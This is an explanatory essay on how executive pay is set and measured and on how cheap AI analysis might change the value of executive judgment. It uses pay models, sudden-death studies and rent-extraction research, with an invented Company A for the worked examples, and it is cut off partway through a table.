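# How to price executive judgment when AI makes analysis cheap

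## What executives are paid for and what cheap analysis could change

Executive pay is what a company gives its chief executive and a few other senior managers, such as the chief financial officer. At large American companies, a chief executive's pay runs to many millions of dollars a year, most of it in shares. Economists disagree about what the money buys. Some of it may buy good decisions from people who are hard to replace, some may reflect the executive's power over the directors who set the pay, and some may make up for the risk of losing money, job and reputation when things go wrong. This disagreement matters more in practice now that artificial intelligence (AI) cheaply does much of the information gathering, forecasting and calculating behind executive decisions. Whether that makes executives worth less or more depends on what companies were paying them for.

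### Who sets the pay

Shareholders own a public company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, and a compensation committee made up of a few directors works out the pay. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules (*Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*) require every member of that committee to be independent, meaning they have no material relationship with the company. The committee approves the chief executive's goals, judges the results against them and sets the pay, alone or with the other independent directors. For other executives, it only recommends pay to the board.

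When the committee sets the long-term part of the chief executive's pay, the exchange wants it to consider the company's performance and shareholder return, what comparable companies award their chief executives, and what the company's own chief executive received in past years. The last two are pay figures, so an award could stay high for some time after the reason for it has gone. The committee may also hire a pay consultant after considering factors such as the other services the consultant's firm sells to the company.

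Shareholders vote on executive pay, but the board can ignore the result, according to *Say-on-Pay and Golden Parachute Votes*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Since 2011 most public companies have had to hold this "say-on-pay" vote at least every three years. It covers the chief executive, the finance chief and at least three other top earners. Maister and Sparling's *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* found that 74.8% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, received at least 90% support. Five companies lost, and all five had made an outsized grant of shares or options.

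The SEC may loosen the rules. In May 2026 it proposed to drop the vote for companies with a public float (the value of shares in outside hands) below $2 billion. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (Kesner and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that these are about 80% of public companies. In November the agency proposed to cut the number of executives whose pay a company must normally disclose from five or more to two, the chief executive and the finance chief (SEC, 2026). Pay for the jobs below them would then be harder to forecast, because much of the public data would disappear unless companies volunteered it. The November proposal is not final, and *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to prepare their 2027 filings under the current rules.

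### What a package contains and what it comes to

An executive's pay package usually includes a salary and a cash bonus. The larger part is shares, which the executive receives after a set period or on meeting set goals. Some companies add stock options, which usually give the executive the right to buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. Total pay means one year's salary and bonus, plus the value of that year's shares and options on the day the company grants them. Perks such as security guards are extra, but they are small.

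Grant-day values are estimates, and the eventual value can differ widely, according to an explanation in WTOP (2026) of how the Associated Press and the pay-data firm Equilar calculate pay. Estimates can also differ between firms. Two data firms reported Elon Musk's 2025 pay from Tesla as $132.3 billion and $158.4 billion.

Published medians for chief executive pay in 2025 differ by a factor of eight, mostly because they cover different companies. The broadest sample, from the firm C-Suite Comp and reported by Fortune (2026), covers about 3,700 public companies and excludes Musk. *CEO Pay Trends* (Chen and Yu, 2026) covers the 500 largest by revenue. The best figure for a typical large company comes from *2026 Equilar* (Batish, 2026), which covers 337 S&P 500 chief executives with at least two fiscal years in the job.

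A fourth figure, $29.4 million, is the median of the 100 largest pay packages among companies with over $1 billion in revenue that had filed by the end of March (Batish, 2026, *Equilar 100*). Another month of filings raised the median of the same kind of list to $39.4 million, as Batish (2026) reported in *Equilar* in June. Such a list includes only the highest-paid executives, so its median is a poor guide to the going rate at large companies. It also includes one-off grants: the head of the furniture seller Wayfair is on it with $280.8 million, up 99,088% in one year.

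| Chief executives counted | Median pay, 2025 | Change on 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,700 public companies, without Musk | $4.75 million | +13% | Fortune |
| 500 largest companies by revenue | $16.9 million | +4.3% | Chen and Yu |
| S&P 500, two years or more in the job | $17.7 million | +5.9% | Batish |
| 100 largest packages, filed by 31 March | $29.4 million | +23.2% | Batish |
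| 100 largest packages, filed by 30 April | $39.4 million | +35.8% | Batish |

Stock awards account for nearly all of the pay gap between the S&P 500 and the top 100. The median stock award is $10.9 million in the S&P 500 and $28.4 million in the later top-100 list, where the median salary is only $1.3 million. Pay does not always rise. *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), shows median S&P 500 pay growing from $3.1 million in 1992 to $10.0 million in 2001, then barely changing over the next thirteen years, to $10.1 million in 2014.

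The calculations from here on use an invented firm, Company A. It is worth $20 billion and pays its chief executive $16 million a year: $1.5 million in salary, $2.5 million in bonus and $12 million in shares. That total is a little under the S&P 500 median and equals 0.08% of the company's value. Each year there is a 3% chance that the board dismisses the chief executive, or about 19% over seven years. Company A would keep its say-on-pay vote under the May proposal unless insiders held more than 90% of the shares.

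### One decision, from data to signature

Suppose Company A makes commercial refrigerators and has to decide whether to close its oldest plant and move the work to a newer one. Staff collect order books, wage bills and repair records. They forecast ten years of demand and estimate that the move would cost $160 million up front and then save $45 million a year. They also estimate a one-in-five chance of losing a big customer during the changeover, which would cost $30 million a year, so they subtract an expected loss of $6 million a year. That leaves an expected saving of $39 million a year, which would pay back the cost of the move in a little over four years. All of this work is analysis, which means gathering information, forecasting and working out the consequences of options.

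Someone still has to decide whether to close the plant. The demand forecast relies on data from the years before a new set of tariffs, and nobody knows how far to discount it. The closure would put 1,400 people out of work in a town where the company once promised to stay, and unions at the other plants would remember the broken promise. The board never wrote down a dollar value for keeping it. Judgment is choosing among options when the goals, weights or evidence cannot be fully written down in advance, and all three are in doubt in this decision.

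Then the chief executive takes the plan to the board, signs it, and must answer for it if the customer leaves. An executive can have this responsibility even when other people analysed the plan and, in effect, chose it.

The line between analysis and judgment can move. If the board adopted a rule that every closure with a payback under five years goes ahead, this choice would become arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. The analysis also contains judgment, since somebody decided to forecast ten years ahead and to put a number on the customer but not on the town.

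Paul Davies, in a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, describes a product that divides the work in the same way. ArabesqueAI's AutoCIO forecasts how shares will perform and builds a portfolio, but a person must first choose between income and growth and decide whether to avoid dirty industries. Davies suspects that AI will probably never make such choices. The distinction holds even if he is wrong, because a task can count as judgment even if a machine turns out to be better at it than a person.

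### Three explanations of the $16 million

One view is that executive pay is the market price of scarce judgment. Few people can make decisions like the plant closure well across a whole company, and small differences in skill matter a great deal at this scale. A chief executive whose decisions raise Company A's value by 0.1% in a year adds $20 million, more than the whole pay package. Companies bid against each other for such people, which sets their pay. Edmans and colleagues call this the shareholder value view, in which boards choose contracts to maximize the company's value to its owners.

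In a less flattering account, executive pay partly reflects the chief executive's influence over the directors who set it. Directors work alongside the chief executive, may owe their seats to that person's goodwill, and are spending other people's money. Some of the pay may therefore be rent extraction, meaning pay above what a board bargaining only for shareholders would have agreed to. In the strong form of this view, executives in effect write their own contracts, and their pay may reflect only a talent for bargaining rather than for running a company.

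Pay may also cover risk and responsibility. Three-quarters of the package at Company A is in shares, which can halve in value before the executive can sell them, and the executive could be dismissed at any time. Most people would accept a smaller sum if it were certain, so a company that insists on uncertain pay has to add a risk premium. The person who signs may also face lawsuits, disgrace and, rarely, prison. Edmans and colleagues discuss risk within the shareholder value view, and their third heading covers regulation, tax and accounting. This section treats risk separately because AI could change what an executive must answer for without changing how scarce good judgment is.

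The explanations can each account for part of the same $16 million. Edmans and colleagues conclude that none of the perspectives they review can explain all the evidence, so the share due to each still has to be estimated.

### What a cheaper input does to other prices

When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it and other prices change. Demand falls for its substitutes, which it can replace, and rises for its complements, which people use with it. When flights get cheaper, for example, fewer people take the night train and more book hotels at their destination. How much hotel prices rise depends on how quickly developers can build more hotels, so a complement's price rises most when its supply is slow to grow.

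Executive work includes both analysis and judgment. Suppose a full study of a large investment costs Company A $2 million, so it commissions only 12 a year, and each takes 20 hours of the chief executive's time, for a total of 240 hours. AI then cuts the cost of a study to $50,000, and 60 investments become worth studying. If all 20 hours were judgment, the company now needs 1,200 hours, five times as many, and the time of someone who chooses well becomes very scarce. But if 15 of the 20 hours went on checking figures and questioning forecasts, and software takes over that work, each study needs only 5 hours of the executive's time. The total is then 300 hours, 60 more than before. With 30 studies instead of 60, it would fall to 150. Cheaper analysis can therefore raise or lower demand for the executive's time, depending on how much of the old job was analysis and how many new decisions become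 worth making.

The price of judgment also depends on supply. Some people make good decisions but are poor at finance, and a board would once have passed them over. If AI makes up for that weakness, more candidates can do the job, and the price of judgment could fall even while companies use more of it.

Cheap analysis need not affect rent and risk in the same way. Directors with their own analysis could check what the chief executive tells them and bargain harder over pay, though the chief executive could also use it to build a better case for a raise. An executive who signs off on 60 large decisions a year is accountable for more than one who signs off on 12.

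### The case for automating the chief executive first

A popular argument for automating chief executives is based on their cost instead. Dunn (2023), in *CEOs are hugely expensive. Why not automate them?*, a New Statesman article first published in 2021, reasoned that a single role as expensive as thousands of workers must be the prime candidate for automation. The New Republic's more recent *Let’s Replace All Corporate Chiefs With AI* starts from the premise that companies adopt AI because people are expensive, and the chief executive is the most expensive person, at 281 times a typical worker's pay in 2024. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 49% of chief executives thought that most or all of their job should be automated, and quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recently calling it "maybe one of the more automatable jobs". Its closing proposal, to replace at least half of Fortune 500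 executives with bots tomorrow, is partly a joke, but its reasoning about cost is serious.

Its weakness is that the cost of a job does not show how easily a machine could do it. Cost shows only how much automation could save, and the saving from replacing one person is modest. Automating the top job at Company A would save $16 million a year, which is what 178 employees cost at the S&P 500's median of $89,744. If the replacement's decisions left the company worth 0.1% less each year, the $20 million loss would exceed the saving. Estimates of how much of the work AI can do do not settle the matter either. The New Republic quotes Anant Agarwal, founder of the online-course company edX, as putting it at 80%, but if companies pay mainly for the other 20%, executive pay could hold steady or rise.

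The argument is on firmer ground where pay is mostly rent, because then the company is overpaying. But in that case the board could hire a cheaper human tomorrow, and would not need AI to do it. Davies offers a version that does not rest on the size of one salary: as software does more of the work, more of the profit should go to owners and less to labour of every rank, bosses included. Even so, Davies expects chief executives to remain well paid as go-betweens for owners and staff. None of this makes the job safe from automation. It means that the answer has to come from the contents of the job, in roughly this order:

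1. Estimate how much of the $16 million reflects scarce judgment.
2. Estimate how much of it is rent extraction.
3. Estimate how much covers risk and responsibility.
4. Measure how much executive analysis AI can do, and at what cost.
5. Choose a past technology to forecast from.
6. Work out how cheap analysis changes the value of the rest of the job.
7. Forecast pay for three executive jobs.
8. Decide who keeps the right to decide.

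## Estimating the part of pay that reflects scarce judgment

There are two main ways to estimate what a chief executive's ability is worth. An assignment model infers it from pay and market values at many companies, assuming that companies compete for the best people. Studies of sudden deaths measure how a company's share price moves when its chief executive dies unexpectedly. The model is better for estimating the going rate at a company of a given size, or for forecasting how pay would change if companies grew or good candidates became more common. The studies of deaths provide better evidence on whether particular chief executives are worth more than their successors, and on how much of the difference shareholders keep. Neither method can separate the value of judgment from the value of everything else a person brings to the job.

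### Two companies and two executives

Suppose Company A, worth $20 billion, and Company B, worth $5 billion, each need a chief executive. There are two candidates, and either company would be worth 0.1% more under the better one. That is $20 million for Company A and $5 million for Company B. Company B would therefore pay the better candidate up to $5 million extra, and Company A can beat that offer and still gain. The better candidate ends up at the larger company, where they add more value.

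In the example, the better executive's premium must be at least $5 million, or Company B would bid more, and at most $20 million, or Company A would take the weaker candidate. The two sides have to bargain over where it falls in that range. With hundreds of companies, the range narrows because each company has a rival of almost the same size that would pay almost as much. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume an unbroken ranking of companies and executives, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Each step up the ranking raises pay by the small gain in talent multiplied by the size of the company at that rank. A top executive's pay is the sum of these increases up to their rank, plus whatever the lowest-ranked executive could earn elsewhere.

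An executive's pay therefore depends on the ability of the people ranked below as well as the executive's own, as Terviö showed in *Studies of Talent Markets* (2003). If the weaker candidate improved until the gap was 0.05%, the premium would fall to between $2.5 million and $10 million, even though the better candidate had not changed. AI that helped weaker candidates catch up would lower top pay in the same way, while AI that improved everyone's ability by the same percentage would raise it.

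### The pay equation

For large companies, Gabaix and Landier reduce the model to one equation:

w = D × R^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value they use |
|---|---|---|
| w | The chief executive's pay for one year | The result |
| S | The company's size: the market value of its shares plus its debt | Varies by company |
| R | The size of a reference company, the 250th largest | $25.0 billion for 2004 |
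| α | How steeply company size falls with rank | About 1 |
| β | How evenly talent is spread: at 1 the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and below 1 they are wider near the top | About 2/3 |
| γ | How an executive's effect grows with company size: at 1, the same talent adds the same percentage everywhere | About 1 |
| D | A constant that sets the overall level of pay and is larger when talent affects earnings more | Fitted to actual pay |

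With these values, the exponent on the company's own size is 1/3. Researchers had found roughly that relationship between pay and size many times, and Gabaix and Landier chose β to match it, so this part of the fit does not test the model.

If the 250th-largest company is now worth $40 billion and pays $17.7 million, the S&P 500 median, then the benchmark for Company A, which is half as large, is $17.7 million times the cube root of one half, or $14.0 million. This calculation treats Company A's $20 billion as the value of its shares plus debt. A real estimate would use current market data, preferably from the same industry. Company A actually pays $16 million. The extra $2 million could reflect an executive who suits the company unusually well, a riskier job or a weak board, but the equation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

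The same equation forecasts different pay increases depending on whether one company grows or all of them do. If Company A alone doubled in value, its benchmark would rise by only 26%. If every large company doubled in value, the benchmark would double too, because Company A's rivals would also gain more from a good executive and would bid more. A stock market boom driven by AI would therefore raise the pay forecast even if executives' work did not change. Using the model to isolate the effect of cheap analysis requires holding company values fixed.

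Very small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if the 250th-largest company replaced its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. The same difference in talent would be worth about $80 million at a company worth $500 billion. In their model, the top-ranked executive earns 530% more than the 250th. At Company A, an improvement of 0.08% would cover the chief executive's whole pay.

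A board can check the size of such differences without the equation. If a company worth $25 billion declines to hire a better chief executive for an extra $25 million, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. Likewise, if Company A turned down a candidate who cost $10 million more, its board would be estimating the gain at under 0.05%. This reasoning assumes that the board is trying to maximize shareholder value. It also concerns ability as the market perceives it, mostly from past results. True ability probably varies more.

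Gabaix and Landier extend the model to other senior jobs by giving each position its own number for how strongly talent affects the company, with smaller numbers for lower-ranking positions. A finance chief's pay can then be calculated in a similar way.

### How well the model fits

The best evidence for the model comes from the decades after 1980. Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest US companies rose sixfold after inflation, and chief executive pay also rose about sixfold. The relationship held in later years that the original study did not cover. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat) reports that company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

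Edmans and colleagues point out that chief executives' pay barely changed between the 1940s and the early 1970s, although companies grew. That history fits poorly with a link between the two. They add that rent extraction might also explain why pay and company size rise together, since a chief executive can take more from a larger company.

Companies also bid for each other's chief executives much less than the model assumes. *The Market for CEOs*, by Jenter and Cziraki, found that more than 80% of new chief executives at large US companies were insiders, meaning current or former employees or board members. Companies hired a sitting chief executive from another firm in only 3% of cases. A credible threat to leave could still push up pay without anyone moving. But the paper also found that pay differences were too small to explain whom boards hired, and concluded that company-specific knowledge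 matters a great deal. If so, much of what makes Company A's chief executive valuable would be worth less to a rival, and bargaining has more influence on the $16 million than the equation allows.

Even a well-measured going rate can include other companies' mistakes. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if one company in ten wanted to pay its chief executive twice as much as similar companies did, all chief executives' pay would double, because the other companies would have to compete. If one in ten wanted to pay half as much, pay would fall by only 9%. Company A's $14.0 million benchmark is therefore an estimate of the market price, which could include overpayment by other companies.

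### What happens to share prices after a sudden death

Boards often replace chief executives when other things at the company are changing too, so it is hard to tell what the new person contributed. A death is different because the board did not choose it. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026) examines 449 deaths of chief executives in office at US public companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, from causes such as car accidents and heart attacks with no earlier reports of illness. The study leaves out suicides because a company's troubles might have helped to cause them.

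For each sudden death, they compared the company's shares with the overall market over four trading days, starting the day before the news. On average the shares fell by about 1%, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Some of that is ordinary noise, because the equivalent figures for a normal four-day period at the same companies were 6.1% and 6.4%.

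The change in share price combines how much better or worse investors expect the successor to be, the cost of the transition and any difference in pay. A fall means shareholders were better off with the old chief executive, even after paying that person. A rise means they preferred the likely successor, so the old chief executive was either a poor match or too expensive. In a frictionless assignment model, the price could never rise, because the company would already have hired the better person. If the price does not move, the old chief executive may have been easy to replace, or may have been taking all of the extra value as pay.

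Shares fell by 3.4% on average after the deaths of chief executives under 59 and rose by 4.4% after the deaths of those over 65. Jenter and colleagues suggest that some older chief executives had become hard to remove. However, age, time in the job, company size and the other characteristics they measured together explain only a small part of the variation in share price reactions.

Investors seem to have known something about the executives' quality, since the price movements predicted later results. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best failed 5.7 points less often.

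These figures are hard to apply to Company A. A 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $200 million, more than twelve years of the chief executive's pay. But most companies in the study were far smaller, and the median company across all 449 deaths had assets of only $92 million. After sudden deaths, shares fell by an average of 6.7% in the smallest third of companies and rose by 1.6% in the largest third, though that rise could be due to chance. The average fall is therefore a poor estimate of what Company A would lose. The deaths also all happened by 2012, so none of the successors had today's AI to help them.

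Falls of 13% and the model's 0.016% can both be right because they come from different comparisons. The model compares two top executives whose skills work equally well at any company, while the death studies compare one particular person with whoever the company could get at short notice, and include the disruption. Losing someone who knows the company well could cost far more than hiring the 250th-best executive instead of the best.

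### Who keeps the match surplus

Match surplus is the extra value a firm has with its current executive rather than the next best one available. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) estimated how executives and shareholders divide this surplus by studying the sudden deaths of 149 US executives, 81 of them chief executives, between 1991 and 2008. If unusually high pay reflects unusual ability, and shareholders keep part of the benefit, share prices should fall further when a highly paid executive dies.

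Their method has four steps:

1. Predict what a replacement would earn from the company's size, its industry and the year.
2. Subtract this from the executive's actual pay, and multiply the difference by the number of years the executive would probably have stayed.
3. Measure how much further share prices fall for each extra dollar of pay.
4. Convert that relationship into a division of the surplus.

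Across all 149 executives, each extra dollar of pay was associated with an extra loss of about 41 cents for shareholders. The surplus was therefore $1.41, of which the executive kept $1, or 71%. In general, if shareholders lose b dollars for each extra dollar of pay, the executive's share is 1/(1 + b). For chief executives alone, the estimated share is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 85%.

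The executive's 65% share of the match surplus consists only of pay above what a replacement would earn, so taking 65% of Company A's $16 million would not measure payment for scarce ability. If a replacement would earn the benchmark of $14.0 million, the extra pay is $2 million a year. Chief executives in the study had an expected 5.17 years left in the job, so the total would be $10.3 million. If that is 65% of the surplus, the whole surplus is $15.9 million and shareholders keep $5.6 million. This is 0.03% of Company A's value, far too little to notice in its share price. The calculation also assumes that the extra $2 million reflects ability.

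The formula probably overstates the executive's share. If there were no relationship between extra pay and share prices, b would be zero and the formula would give the executive 100%. Random errors in predicting a replacement's pay weaken the measured relationship, which pushes the estimate toward 100%. The average also combines very different cases. Share prices rose after 63 of the 149 deaths, and Nguyen and Nielsen take this as a sign that those executives cost more than they contributed.

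Other estimates of the executive's share are much lower. Nguyen and Nielsen cite 2% from Gabaix and Landier's model and about 20% from Terviö's. The estimates differ mainly because each study compares the executive with a different alternative. Terviö estimated that the 1,000 largest US companies would have lost $25–37 billion in value in 1999 if all their chief executives had been only as able as the one at the 1,000th. The chief executives earned about $5 billion, or 14–20% of that amount. Gabaix and Landier's 2% includes no match surplus. Jenter and colleagues note that this surplus is zero in Gabaix and Landier's model because the next executive in an unbroken ranking is practically identical.

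One executive could fit all three percentages. Suppose Company A's chief executive adds $800 million a year compared with a far weaker manager, but much less compared with stronger candidates:

| Compared with | Extra value per year | Part the executive keeps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A far weaker manager | $800 million | $16 million | 2% |
| The chief executive of the 1,000th-largest company | $80 million | $16 million | 20% |
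| The next best candidate | $3.1 million | $2 million | 65% |

Averaging these percentages would make no sense. A board negotiating with its current chief executive needs the last comparison, because the next best candidate is the person it would hire instead. Someone asking what the economy gains from able executives needs a weaker baseline.

Pay may also respond unevenly to new information. Nguyen and Nielsen describe a 2013 study by Taylor, which found that chief executives receive about half of the gain when news about their ability is good and bear none of the loss when it is bad. If that pattern continues, pay could rise fairly soon after AI makes an executive more valuable, but if AI makes the executive less valuable, pay might not fall until the board hires a successor.

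### Executives who fall ill or change companies

Illness provides different evidence because the chief executive keeps the job but has less time for it. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied chief executives in Denmark who went into hospital and, according to Jenter and colleagues, found that profitability and investment fell and financial distress became more likely. The companies presumably still had the same staff to prepare forecasts and reports, so some of the value seems to come from the chief executive's time and effort. But a hospital stay also interrupts negotiations, customer visits and staff meetings, so the study cannot show how much of the loss came from worse decisions.

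Another approach is to follow executives from one company to the next. If profits or spending shift in the same direction wherever an executive goes, that person may be the cause. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) used this method and found large effects on both performance and policy, but Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) could not reproduce the result in a larger sample. Another basic problem is that boards choose whom to hire. A board that has already decided to cut costs may look for a known cost-cutter, and the cuts will then seem to be the executive's doing. Given the failed replication, this evidence deserves less weight than the evidence from deaths.

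Fee and colleagues also examined 109 deaths of chief executives at US public companies and found no unusual changes in performance. Jenter and colleagues found no change on average either, but showed that large gains and losses cancelled out. Finding no average effect is therefore weak evidence that chief executives are interchangeable.

An executive's value depends partly on how well they fit the company. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) divided chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings across several departments, and "managers", who mostly meet one-on-one with people in core functions. Companies that hired leaders did better, although a new chief executive took three years to make a difference. Leaders were not better everywhere, and the researchers, based on their estimates, attribute the gap to companies having the wrong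 type of chief executive for their needs.

Better selection of managers can bring large improvements even outside business. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform in Chile that introduced competitive recruitment and higher pay for the heads of public hospitals. Deaths in those hospitals fell by 8%. The new recruits had often studied management, while many of the people they replaced were doctors with no management training. This is good evidence that managers matter, but it does not show what higher pay alone would have achieved, because recruitment changed too.

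### Why none of these methods isolates judgment

When a chief executive dies, the company loses that person's judgment and analysis, but also friendships with customers, knowledge of the staff, hard work and ability to persuade people. The change in share price reflects all of these losses. The assignment model defines talent just as broadly, as anything that makes a company more valuable and that other companies would pay for. Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, found that differences in pay come mostly from differences between companies, and that the implied differences in ability, which include all of these qualities and not just judgment, are small.

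To price one skill, researchers would need a model in which executives and companies match on several characteristics. *CEO turnover in a competitive assignment framework* uses such a model to explain why boards replace more chief executives when an industry is doing badly. To apply this approach to AI, researchers would need pay data for many executives and separate measures of their judgment, analysis and other abilities.

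Attributing all of an executive's pay to one skill can ruin a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both start with Company A's benchmark of $14.0 million. The first attributes all of it to judgment, expects cheap analysis to make judgment 30% more valuable, and forecasts pay of $18.2 million. The second attributes all of it to analysis, expects the price of analysis to fall by 90%, and forecasts $1.4 million. They agree on the current market rate and could agree about what AI will do, so almost all of the difference comes from how they classify the pay.

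Suppose, for illustration, that $3 million of the benchmark pays for analysis, $6 million for judgment and $5 million for relationships, effort and leadership. With the same two price changes, and the last part unchanged, the total falls about 6%, to $13.1 million. It would be $9.5 million if analysis were $6 million and judgment $3 million, and $16.1 million if analysis were $1 million, judgment $10 million and the rest $3 million. None of the studies above shows which division is closest to the truth, so a forecaster should try several and report the range.

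If Company A's chief executive turned out to be a brilliant negotiator who leaves nearly all the analysis to others, a forecast of how cheap analysis will affect the executive's pay should change. If it doesn't, the forecaster has probably made the error of applying a single percentage to everything the executive does.

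## Estimating the part of pay that is rent extraction

Company A pays its chief executive $2 million a year more than the $14.0 million benchmark for its size. The gap alone does not prove that the $2 million is rent extraction, because nobody knows what a board bargaining only for shareholders would have paid. Researchers instead look for signs that boards bargained less hard, such as pay that rises when the executive has done nothing to earn it, or pay that is higher when no large shareholder is watching. They have found such signs at many companies but disagree about how much money is involved.

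### An executive can be overpaid and still worth the money

Suppose Company A pays its chief executive $16 million a year. Before pay, the executive adds $10 million a year more than the next best candidate, who would cost $14 million, so shareholders are better off keeping the executive at any pay below $24 million. But if the executive's best offer elsewhere is worth $14.5 million, a tough board might have settled at $15 million. In that case, $1 million of the executive's pay is rent, even though shareholders are still $8 million a year better off than they would be with the other candidate.

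At another company, the chief executive might add no more than the replacement would. A board bargaining for shareholders would then pay $14 million at most, so the whole $2 million would be rent.

This is why an executive's share of the match surplus does not measure rent. In the first case, the executive gets $2 million of a $10 million surplus, and only half of that $2 million is rent. Share prices after executives' sudden deaths have the same limitation, since they can show that an executive was worth the pay but not that a tougher board would have paid as much.

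### Why directors might not bargain hard

Bebchuk, Fried and Walker (2002), in *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation*, argued that executives have power over their own pay and use it to extract rent. A shorter version of the argument, in Bebchuk and Fried's *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (2003), starts from the directors' own interests. Directors usually want to keep their seats, which paid an average of $152,626 at the 200 largest US companies in 2001. To be re-elected, they need a place on the company's list of candidates, which is normally the only list shareholders see, and the chief executive influences who is on it.

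Directors also lose little by being generous. A director who owned 0.01% of Company A would have a $2 million stake but would bear only $200 of a $2 million overpayment, and losing $200 is much less unpleasant than arguing with the chief executive. Hiring from outside helps only partly, because the directors will soon be working with the new chief executive and would have to restart the search if negotiations failed.

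The threat of a takeover does not stop rent extraction, according to Bebchuk and Fried. Hostile buyers in the late 1990s paid an average of 40% above the market price, so managers could waste a good deal of value before a takeover became worthwhile. The main limit on pay is outrage. If a package looks indefensible to shareholders or the press, it embarrasses the directors, who may lose support. Executives therefore have a reason to prefer forms of pay that outsiders find hard to see or value.

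The theory predicts higher pay, or pay less tied to performance, where boards are weak, where there is no large outside shareholder, where few institutions such as pension funds own shares, and where managers have strong defenses against takeovers. Bebchuk and Fried accept that market forces shape pay as well as managers' power, but they think pay departs substantially from what shareholders would want.

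Some companies did hide pay. A stock option is worth more if its fixed purchase price is low, so companies picked a past day when the share price was low and pretended to have granted the options then. A survey by Edmans and colleagues reports that this backdating affected about 30% of firms between 1996 and 2005. It nearly disappeared once companies had to report grants within two days. Similarly, companies that had not previously reported perks cut them by 34% after disclosure became compulsory in 2006.

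Secrecy is not always a sign of rent, because a board might also hide a fair package from hostile politicians or journalists. An analyst who finds an obscure pension or bonus plan should therefore work out what it is worth before deciding that it is excessive. Fear of hostile attention is a poor excuse for backdating, which was accounting fraud and tax evasion.

### Do boards pay for luck?

If a heat wave raises the value of every refrigerator maker by 10%, Company A's chief executive deserves no credit for it. The board could subtract the industry's gain before calculating the bonus. The executive would still have the same reason to work hard, and would bear less risk from events outside anyone's control. Economists call it "pay for luck" when boards leave the gain in.

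Oil companies are good subjects for this test because the world oil price strongly affects their value and no single executive controls it. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each company's value changes with the oil price.
2. Keep only the changes in value that the oil price predicts.
3. Measure how much pay rises with those changes.
4. Compare the result with how much pay rises when company value goes up for any reason.

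If boards removed luck completely, step 3 would give zero. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) applied the test to the 51 largest US oil companies between 1977 and 1994. When a company's value rose by 10%, pay rose by 3.8%, and when the oil price caused that rise, pay rose by 3.5%. Boards seemed to make almost no distinction between the two kinds of gain. However, the true figure for oil could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 7%.

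*Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) repeated the exercise with data on 78 companies from 1992 to 2016. Pay rose by 2.9% for a 10% rise in company value from any cause, and by 1.9% when oil prices drove the rise. The 1.9% estimate fell to 1.3% with adjustments for companies also hiring more staff and investing more when oil was expensive, and to 0.3% with an adjustment for a curved trend in pay over time. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, which is unsurprising because every company in the sample faced the same oil prices.

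Even a loyal board might have reasons to pay for luck. A good executive is worth more at a larger company. Under Gabaix and Landier's equation, if Company A grew by 10% and the 250th-largest company did not, the going rate would rise by 3.2% with no rent, which is well within the range of the oil estimates. Rivals in a booming industry might also poach the executive. This reason is less convincing for oil companies because, as Davis and Hausman note, they seldom hire from outside their industry.

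Directors also give fairness as a reason for leaving luck in pay. Many of the 203 directors of British public companies surveyed in *CEO compensation* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2023) thought chief executives should benefit from an upswing because investors do. Companies owned by private equity funds do not remove luck from pay more often than others, even though their owners have a lot of money at stake and usually sit on the board. Failing to remove luck is therefore weak evidence of rent extraction.

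### Good luck and bad luck

Pay for luck helps an executive most if it is lopsided. If pay falls as much in bad years as it rises in good ones, it mainly adds risk, which most executives would rather avoid. Garvey and Milbourn (2006) reported that pay was lopsided. An earlier version of their paper, *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2003), estimated that the average executive loses 25% less from bad luck than they gain from good luck. Researchers came to treat this asymmetry as a standard sign of rent extraction.

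The result has not held up well. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, pointed out that a researcher running this test has to make at least 17 decisions, such as which companies count as the industry and whether to use monthly or annual returns. They tried more than 200 combinations, and fewer than 3% showed a statistically significant bias in the executive's favor. They reproduced the original finding, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method.

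Oil may be an exception. Davis and Hausman found that a 10% change in the oil price changed pay by 2.0% when prices were rising but only 0.6% when they were falling. Oil prices are a cleaner measure of luck than industry averages, but Daniel and colleagues covered all industries and found no such difference when they examined industries separately, so their result is the better guide for a refrigerator maker. Executives can also lose their jobs through bad luck, since boards dismiss more of them when the whole industry does badly, and these pay figures don't include that loss.

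### Company A in a lucky year

A 10% industry-wide rise would add $2 billion to Company A's value. The table applies the estimates to the $16 million pay of Company A's chief executive. The all-industry figure comes from Daniel and colleagues, who found that each 1% of lucky return added $13,056 to average pay of about $4.4 million. A 10% lucky return would therefore add about 3.0% to pay.

| Basis of the estimate | Rise in pay | At Company A |
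|---|---|---|
| Oil companies, 1992–2016, allowing for staff and investment | 1.3% | $0.2 million |
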